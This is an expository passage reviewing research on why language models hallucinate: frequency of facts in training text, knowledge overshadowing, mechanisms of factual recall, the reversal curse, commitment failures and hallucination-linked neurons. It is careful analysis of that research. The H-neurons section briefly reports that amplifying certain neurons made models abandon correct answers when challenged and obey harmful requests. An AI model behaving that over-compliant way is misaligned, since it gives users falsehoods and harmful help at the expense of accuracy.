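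Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm prefers smaller languages. Of the candidates it has reached on the list, it keeps those that fit the examples and are subsets of every earlier candidate that fits. It then writes from the last one it kept. Here that is language 3, so it might write 5, which is valid in every remaining language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains why this works in general. After enough examples, the algorithm always keeps the true language, and any later ones it keeps are subsets of the true language.

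The generator loses breadth, meaning how much of the valid text it can produce. In this example, the true language may be all whole numbers, which would make every number below −1 valid, but the generator will write none of them until the adversary reveals one.

No generator can guarantee both validity and full breadth for this list. Suppose that, for one generator, the set of numbers it has seen or could write will eventually equal the true language. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until that set is exactly "0 and above". This must happen, because "0 and above" could be the true language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the set is "−1 and above", then does the same with −2, and so on. Over the whole game it reveals every whole number, so the true language is all whole numbers, but the generator's set has been too small infinitely many times.

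Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a similar argument to explain Gold's result, but they leave open whether generators in general must give up breadth. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that later work answered this question for a large family of language models.

They compare writing from too large a language to hallucination, and writing from too small a one to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of the variety it should. This resembles the trade-off between abstention and coverage, but here the program can avoid error by writing about something else, which doesn't help a user who wants one person's birthday. The theorem also requires that the candidates can be numbered. If infinitely many people could each have any birthday, there would be too many possible worlds to number, and the theorem would not apply.

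### Two later arguments

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) makes a different argument, based on how a model combines its internal parts. It treats parts such as attention heads as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge of the answer. When the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer.

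Karpowicz proves excess confidence, but an overconfident answer can still be true. For a Transformer, the size of the excess also depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, even though the division doesn't change the model's output. Karpowicz states in the revised paper that it does not prove that every model or every query must fail, so it is not a second proof that hallucination is inevitable.

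*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) adds less. It extends the diagonal argument to models that output probabilities, then adds two familiar limits: no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, and no model can store more information than it has capacity for. The paper also describes an "oracle escape", a model that consults an outside source and copies its answer. The proof that this model never hallucinates assumes that the source is always right. Real search results can be wrong or out of date, and a model can misreport even a correct text. Xu and colleagues had already noted that their Theorem 3 does not apply to models that retrieve outside information.

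## How a fact's frequency in training affects the answer

The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts that appear once in the training text, but researchers have to measure how accurate models are on facts that appear ten or ten thousand times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large set and compared those counts with the accuracy of models' answers.

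### Counting the documents behind a question

To find documents that state a given fact, the researchers used entity linking, in which a program matches names in a text to entries in a database. A search for exact wording would miss most of these documents, because people can state the same fact in many ways. The researchers recorded which entries each document mentions across 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

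A relevant document does not necessarily say where Dante was born. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful. So if 100 documents are counted as relevant to a fact, only about 33 may state it.

Accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents in every model tested. The largest, an open model called BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

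People who answered with the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the question's subject, or only its answer. Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appeared together, neither count was related to accuracy, so a famous subject doesn't help much unless the training text also connects it to the answer.

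### Training again without the documents

To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They grouped trivia questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the rest and gave both models the same questions.

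The second model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

This is good evidence of a causal link, because both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap between them. However, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also compares only all the relevant documents with none of them, so it doesn't confirm the shape of the curve in between.

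### Popularity and model size

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a more easily obtained measure of frequency, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They took 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the database Wikidata and turned them into about 14,000 questions. This dataset, PopQA, includes many more obscure subjects than earlier datasets. Page views only approximate training frequency, but they are available even when the training text is secret.

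Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects, those with more than about 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. A version of GPT-3, which probably had about 175 billion parameters, scored 19%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, because a person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a fair guess for the colour of something unfamiliar.

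Kandpal and colleagues are more positive about model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, but slowly. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters, thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any model they tested, so they mainly illustrate how slow the gains were. The two studies are compatible, since PopQA's least popular subjects are probably rarer than those in the dataset Kandpal and colleagues used.

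*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones, but even on popular subjects it answered only 48% of the paper's general-knowledge questions correctly.

All of these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. The training text of most current assistants isn't public, so the recent evidence is indirect. The failures on PGGB in November 2025 suggest that rarity still matters, as do the higher hallucination rates that Thoresen and Smart found in 2026 for languages with less training text. Neither result includes an accuracy for obscure facts that we could compare with PopQA's 15% to 19%.

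### Frequent but wrong pairings

A count of relevant documents leaves out the text that connects the subject with something else. Kang and Choi (2023) counted both kinds of text in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They gave the open model GPT-J the start of a sentence, such as "Bell Labs is owned by". For each possible answer, they counted the documents in GPT-J's training data, The Pile, that mention it together with Bell Labs, and they compared these counts with the model's answer.

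| Start of the sentence | Correct answer (documents shared with the subject) | GPT-J's answer (documents shared with the subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which belongs to Nokia. The link between Bell Labs and Nokia isn't rare, since 1,744 documents mention both. But Google appears with Bell Labs three times as often, perhaps because many engineers have worked at both. Kang and Choi use the term "co-occurrence bias" for this tendency to choose the name that appears more often with the subject.

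In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often in the training data than the correct answer did. This share was 15% when the correct answer ranked around second among the words that appeared with the subject, and 85% when it ranked around 64th. Random guessing would explain only a small part of that increase. An answer in 64th place has more words above it, but a random guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would seldom land on one of those 63. The other 62% of errors need a different explanation, because in those the model didn't prefer a word that appeared with the subject more often.

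Co-occurrence often predicts the right answer, which may be why models learn to rely on it. Given a list of answers of the right type, a simple program that chose the one appearing most often with the subject got about 60% of the facts right. GPT-J did no better when limited to the same list.

The bias also persisted after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 70% of the facts, accuracy on the rest rose but was still lowest where the subject and the correct answer rarely appeared together. Removing the frequent pairs from the fine-tuning data helped models memorise the rare facts left in it, but did not help with rare facts that appeared only in the test. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu similarly report that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text about new facts tend to learn which words appear together instead of the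 facts.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A model may give an answer that is common in its training data even when a word in the question rules it out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's training data and none of female ones.

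They call this knowledge overshadowing, which means that a more frequent association displaces the less frequent one that the question calls for. In their notation, A is the dominant part of the prompt ("AI scientists"), B is the neglected part ("female") and y is the answer. Overshadowing occurs when

p(y | A and B) ≈ p(y | A)

so the model answers almost as if B were missing.

Facts are worded in too many ways in real training text to count exactly how often each one appears. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, therefore trained models on statements made of random tokens. They paired each common group of statements with a rare one that shared most of its tokens, and a short distinguishing part determined the ending. An English equivalent would be "Happy New" followed by "Year" in the common group and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day" in the rare one.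 A model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" has combined parts of two correct statements into a false one.

The researchers measured a relative hallucination rate:

R = (share of rare prompts that get the common ending) / (share of common prompts that get the common ending)

The division allows for models that haven't learned even the common statement. They varied three quantities while keeping the other two fixed:

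- P, relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- L, relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" distinguishes it from a question about politicians, so L is 7.
- S is the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

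The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the law is

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The formulas for L and S have the same form. In practice, multiplying P by ten always adds the same number of percentage points.

These errors differ from the museum example, where the pages conflicted and matching the training text meant giving both directors some probability. Here the distinguishing part always determines the ending, so a model that predicted the text perfectly would make no errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to over-generalisation, in which the model applies the common pattern where it doesn't belong. The 2024 experiments support this explanation, because hallucination also increased with stronger weight decay, a standard setting that encourages models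 to generalise.

### A worked prediction

The 2024 experiments on random tokens give enough figures to try the law. GPT-J had a hallucination rate of 76.6% when the common statements outnumbered the rare ones by 10 to 1, and 85.2% at 25 to 1. The slope is therefore

α = (85.2 − 76.6) / log₁₀(25/10) = 8.6 / 0.398 ≈ 21.6 points for each tenfold increase

The prediction for 100 to 1 is 76.6 + 21.6 = 98.2%, and Zhang and colleagues observed 98.3%. The same calculation is less accurate for one of the other models in the table.

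| Model | Observed at 10:1 | Observed at 25:1 | Predicted at 50:1 | Observed at 50:1 | Predicted at 100:1 | Observed at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 76.6% | 85.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 92.0% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 111.6% | 94.7% | 142.9% | 99.5% |

Pythia's rate jumped between the first two ratios and then levelled off near 100%, so a straight line through those two points soon rises above 100%. The law can hold only over a limited range, and two measurements may be too few to fit it.

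In a harder test in 2025, the group fitted the law to models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict errors in models fine-tuned on English questions. The average relative error was 8.0%, so a true rate of 50% would typically get a prediction of about 46% or 54%. That is impressive, but the English tasks were artificial too. In one example, the training data gave "Dubai" as the location of five unrelated invented events and "Istanbul" as the location of a sixth. A model could get the sixth wrong just by learning that the answer is usually Dubai, which isn't quite the same as confusing two facts about the world.

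Relative length can affect a large model's answer without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the chance of finding a live cat after putting a dead one in Schrödinger's box, and it correctly answered 0%. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, it answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. The longer prompt still included the word "dead", but the word made up a smaller share of the text. The training data was the same both times, so a count of training documents can't explain the change. However, this is only one example, chosen to illustrate the theory.

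### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend the idea from two competing statements to any combination of words. A subsequence is some of the tokens of a text in their original order, with or without gaps between them. The association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a piece of output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output) ]

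Suppose a name appears in 0.1% of all outputs but in 2% of those whose prompt mentions *The Lion King*. The association between the title and the name, Ψ, is the natural log of the ratio of these two rates, ln 20, or about 3. If the subsequences in a prompt act independently, their associations with each possible answer add up, and the model gives the answer with the larger total.

Their main example is a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but OLMo tended to name singers such as Elton John, who was born elsewhere. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John an even more likely answer, because he wrote songs for the film. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen, assuming both names are equally common overall.

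| Part of the prompt | Association with Elton John | Association with Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "born in New York" | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total without the film | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| "Lion King" | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total with the film | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The sentence about the film is no evidence that the singer is Elton John, but it changes the answer.

Sun and colleagues trace a hallucination by making 512 variants of the prompt, replacing random tokens with similar ones ("born" might become "died"). They run the model on each variant and look for the tokens whose presence makes the false output most likely. The search starts with single tokens and adds others one at a time, keeping the 20 best combinations at each step. They then test the tokens they found by putting them into new prompts, with random words or text from another model between them.

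In one case, a user gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary, but the model described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks. The search traced this error to pieces of the web address. GPT-4o named the same paper even when the rest of the prompt was a jumble of languages or was about a cat jumping over the moon.

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping half of the prompt's tokens reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time across seven kinds of question. The best older method for finding influential words reached 19.8%. Because the researchers changed the prompt and observed the output, this is causal evidence that particular words trigger particular errors.

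The link to the training text is weaker. For OLMo, researchers searched about 400 million training documents for each set of trigger words and computed the share that also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the words triggered the error. The correlation is strong but accounts for only about half of the variation, and nobody retrained the model without those documents to test whether they caused the errors.

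Sun and colleagues also use associations to explain at least a dozen other causes of hallucination, including rare facts, outdated text and random word choice. This makes the framework less informative, because almost any error can be attributed after the fact to a strong or weak association. The tracing experiments do support its more specific prediction that the same words will trigger the same falsehood in unrelated prompts.

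### Facts that a model knows but does not use

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the fact or fails to apply it. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models say to walk. They presumably have the information that a car wash requires a car, but short distances are usually associated with walking in ordinary text.

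In their theory, a prompt contains cues, and each cue points to a task the model has learned, such as choosing transport by distance. One cue leads to the right answer and the other is a shortcut to a wrong one. Under their assumptions,

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (training frequency of the shortcut / training frequency of the right path) × (confidence of the shortcut / confidence of the right path)

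If the shortcut is 20 times as frequent and both paths have equal confidence, the wrong answer is at least about 20 times as likely as the right one.

The theorem assumes that the prompt itself doesn't favour either cue, and under that assumption frequency determines the answer almost by definition. Hu and colleagues say the assumption describes cues that rarely appear together in training. If they often appear together, the model may have learned which one matters. The theory therefore predicts that text combining the two cues would help more than further text about either one alone, but testing this would require a controlled training run.

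The researchers tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families with web search turned off. Each of 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models saw only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, and many errors remained even when the model answered those questions correctly. A count of training documents would not predict these errors, because the model had evidently learned the relevant facts.

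On 500 everyday questions similar to the car wash question, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed these questions to cause errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. They showed that the models had learned facts they failed to apply, but without access to the commercial models' training text, they couldn't show that frequency was the reason.

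### Why more data or a larger model may not help

Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents supporting a popular answer and 10 supporting a rarer one that is correct for some questions. Collecting ten times as much text of the same kind would raise the counts to 10,000 and 100. According to the curve from Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy on the rare fact should rise by about ten points. According to the overshadowing law, accuracy should stay the same, because the ratio is still 100 to 1. No experiment here compares the two predictions directly. Both may be partly right, since a model has to learn the rare fact before the popular answer can displace it.

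Adding text from a new source may not change the ratio much either. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five training collections, including Wikipedia and several based on web pages. The rank correlations between collections were between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that were rare in one collection were usually rare in the others.

Training also favours frequent patterns. In a simplified model of training, Sun and colleagues prove that the correction a pattern gets at each step is at most proportional to its frequency times the size of the error. A pattern that appears in one text in a thousand, with an error of 0.1, can get about 100 times as much correction as one in a million with an error of 0.9. The rare pattern may therefore stay wrong long after the common one is nearly right.

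The effect of model size is much less certain than the effect of popularity. Larger models recall more facts, but in most of the overshadowing experiments they also gave the common answer in place of the rare one more often. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented events and their dates at a ratio of 100 to 1, the rate of this error was 26.3% for a model with 410 million parameters and 70.5% for Llama 2 with 7 billion, though these models differ in more than size. Among Pythia models trained on random tokens at the same ratio, the smallest had a rate of 95.8%, slightly higher than the 92.7% of a model more than 17 times as large.

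Changing the model's input, or how the system uses the model's probabilities, may help more. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval, which adds text from a search to the prompt, worked well for rare facts. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. But retrieval could make large models worse on popular subjects when the search returned misleading text.

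Retrieval is less obviously useful when the model gives too little weight to a word already in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing the model's probabilities with and without that word. Asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, one model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. If the full question gives Bengio a probability of 0.30 and a correct name 0.10, and removing "African" changes these to 0.40 and 0.01, the method divides each name's first probability by its second and takes the natural logarithm. Bengio scores −0.29 and the correct name scores 2.30, so the method chooses the correct name. On questions built to cause overshadowing, this raised one model's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without any retraining, so the model had already learned what it needed for at least those additional correct answers.

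## How a model recalls a fact and where recall fails

A model that names Yoshua Bengio as an African researcher may have learned a correct name but failed to produce it. Counts of training documents can't show what went wrong, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity while it answers.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, and adds the output of both to the running vector at each token:

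new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights for only that token and the ones before it, then adds information from them to the token's vector in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every token that could come next.

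Researchers can apply this final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens. In layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2, for example, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The result only approximates what the vector contains, and is less accurate in early layers.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They studied each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and found that recall happens in three steps.

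First, the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. For Beats Music, the vector at "Music" gains information about the company, including its connection with Apple. To measure this, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring tokens from the logit lens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. Most of the added information comes from the feed-forward blocks. Setting the output of ten consecutive feed-forward blocks to zero at that token in the early layers cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

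Second, information about the relation, "is owned by", passes to the last token, "by". Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last token to earlier tokens, across several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. This effect peaked in later layers, so the information about the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

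Third, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. By then, the vector at "by" encodes the ownership relation, and the vector at "Music" contains many facts about the company. In GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the last position's attention output in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. This extraction rate fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention picks it out from many candidates instead of copying the strongest one. Extraction also depends on enrichment, the first step. Replacing the subject's vector with a version from before enrichment reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

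These interventions are good evidence for the order of the steps, but the sizes of the effects are less reliable. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt disrupts the prediction whatever that token is, and when the researchers left it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The account is also incomplete, since for almost a third of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was not the top-ranked token in any attention output.

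Recall could fail at each step. If the early layers add nothing about an obscure company, there is no owner to extract. If the relation doesn't reach the last token, the model may give some other fact about the company. If extraction fails, the model may give the wrong owner even though the right one is available. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their experiments don't show which of these failures occur.

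### Failures to enrich and failures to extract

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the same account to wrong answers. They gave Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J about 80,000 fill-in prompts, each with one correct answer. They then used the logit lens on the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject.

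If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama 2) in at least one layer, they concluded that enrichment had worked and classed the error as an extraction failure. Otherwise they classed it as an enrichment failure.

| | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion | GPT-J, 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
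| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

In most of Llama 2's errors, the feed-forward blocks had apparently retrieved the right answer and later layers had failed to select it. The subjects in these cases tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, which fits the earlier evidence on competition from frequent facts. In enrichment failures, the associations with both answers were weaker.

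To test what caused the failures, the researchers ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's name. They kept the noise samples that shifted the model towards the right answer. They then swapped one internal vector between the two runs and measured how much the model's preference for the wrong answer changed. The vectors with the largest effect came mainly from feed-forward blocks in the lower layers for enrichment failures, and mainly from attention in the upper layers for extraction failures.

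The noise made the model prefer the right answer in about 55% of attempts for extraction failures, but only 14% for enrichment failures. Random noise adds no knowledge, so the right answer was probably recoverable more often in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues report an average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures. This contradicts their statement that the models were less certain in enrichment failures.

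The split between the two kinds of failure seems real, but the percentages depend on the 1% cutoff. A common answer such as "France" might rank among the top 320 tokens for almost any European subject, whether or not the model had learned the fact. The extraction category also covers every error that isn't an enrichment failure, including any in which the relation never reached the last token.

The difference between Pythia and GPT-J is hard to explain. Both models were trained on The Pile and are similar in size, and GPT-J was slightly more accurate. These facts count against Yu and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J lacks general knowledge compared with newer models. The logit lens may work differently on the two models.

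Yu and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that strengthens the right answer in the feed-forward outputs and weakens the wrong one in the attention outputs. They trained Llama 2 on questions it had answered wrongly, then tested it on paraphrases of those questions. Accuracy on one dataset was 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also kept 95.5% of its previously correct answers, compared with 82.3%. This gives the diagnosis some support, because training aimed at both steps worked better than training on the answer alone.

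### Facts learned in one direction

Recall can also fail when a question reverses the order in which a model learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their main test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the models were no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than a random name.

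The training objective may explain this. In that sentence, the model has to predict the film from the name but never the name from the film. Training therefore teaches the early layers to enrich "Daphne Barrington" with the film, but not to enrich the film's title with her name.

Experiments with other training objectives support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a task that gives a name and asks for the description, while Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways too, so stronger evidence comes from changing only how Llama was fine-tuned, which raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

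More training text may not solve the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that it persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did far better on reversed questions.

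### Questions with two steps

Some questions require a model to recall one fact before it can look up another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) found that models identify Lennon in the early layers and look up his spouse in later ones.

This order can cause a failure even when the model has learned both facts. If the early feed-forward blocks supply the facts about Lennon, a vector that comes to represent him only after those blocks can't pass through them again, and the later layers may not contain the same information. Biran and colleagues present this as a possible cause of errors. A model that first writes out "John Lennon" should be able to avoid the problem, because the name then passes through all the layers as part of the text.

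### Right answers that lose at the first token

A model can also assign considerable probability to the right answer and still write a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this at the first token of short answers. An answer can begin in several ways, so they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted wording:

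P(right answer) = sum of P(token) over the accepted first tokens

In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Saint" | 0.244 |
| "C" | 0.131 |
| "St" | 0.115 |
| All accepted first tokens together | 0.501 |
| "Mos", which begins a wrong answer | 0.312 |

The system always picked the single most probable token, so it wrote "Mos", although the right answer had more probability in total.

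Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer's total is at least 0.2. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. Among the nine instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest model and 47% in the largest Llama model. The researchers conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers to questions whose right answers they have learned.

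That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer and a later one did not, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine rather than Smith, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two. Cases where the first token was already wrong are clearer, and they made up 2.9% to 10.2% of hallucinations.

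The scoring may also add to the total. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the listed wordings, so a correct answer in an unlisted wording would count as a hallucination and could easily look like a commitment failure.

Splitting the right answer's probability between wordings matters mostly in small models and base models. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one wording held 99% of the right answer's probability on average when the first token was wrong. The wrong token had 1.45 times the right answer's total probability. Even in the 1-billion-parameter version, this ratio averaged 1.13. Adding up the wordings' probabilities before choosing an answer, which Yeom and colleagues propose but did not test, would therefore correct only some of these errors.

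Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in their wrong choices. In these cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of all sizes. This agrees with the earlier finding that post-training makes models overconfident. However, the comparison is not direct, because the base models often began with filler words, so their first token was not always the start of an answer.

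### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the neurons that are active when a model makes something up. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its feed-forward block's output while the model wrote the answer:

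contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the block's total output vector

A simple classifier learned to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that reduced the neurons it used to between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. It correctly classified 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, half of which were wrong, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

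The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, for five of the models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the invented medicine "volor pri octacap". For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests, though the effect was not steady in every model. They conclude that these neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of accuracy. This tendency could affect whether a model answers or abstains, but the tests did not measure how often the models gave false answers to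 ordinary questions.

Classifiers trained on the assistants also predicted errors in the corresponding base models. This suggests that the pattern arises during pretraining, although a base model's neurons may predict errors without causing them.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the search on two related models with 4 billion parameters each. A few neurons were again enough to predict hallucination, but the results cast doubt on the importance of the particular neurons selected. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons outside the selected set, so the classifier could have chosen others that carry much the same information. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

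Switching the neurons off had little effect. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, though one might expect removing a cause of hallucination to raise it. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the drop may mean that the model declined more questions, which would fit the idea of over-compliance. As a control, they switched off random neurons in the same layers and accuracy was 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons. They did not check whether switching the neurons off damaged the model's other abilities.

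### Concepts activated by noise

A model may also produce content that its input gives no reason for. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's running vector into features, directions that correspond to recognisable concepts. Each vector becomes a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

vector ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + … + constant

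Researchers gave a vision model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained autoencoders on its internal activity. Although the autoencoders had never processed a real picture, many of the features they found responded to a single kind of object in photographs. Some also affected the vision model's output. Adding one of these features to the model's activity changed its label for all 32 unrelated test images to the feature's concept.

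Suresh and colleagues then scrambled ordinary text and gave it to Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. The more thoroughly they scrambled the text, the more autoencoder features were active, especially in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on input that lacks them. But they trained these autoencoders on normal text, and an autoencoder may need more features to approximate an unfamiliar vector even if the model is not using more concepts.

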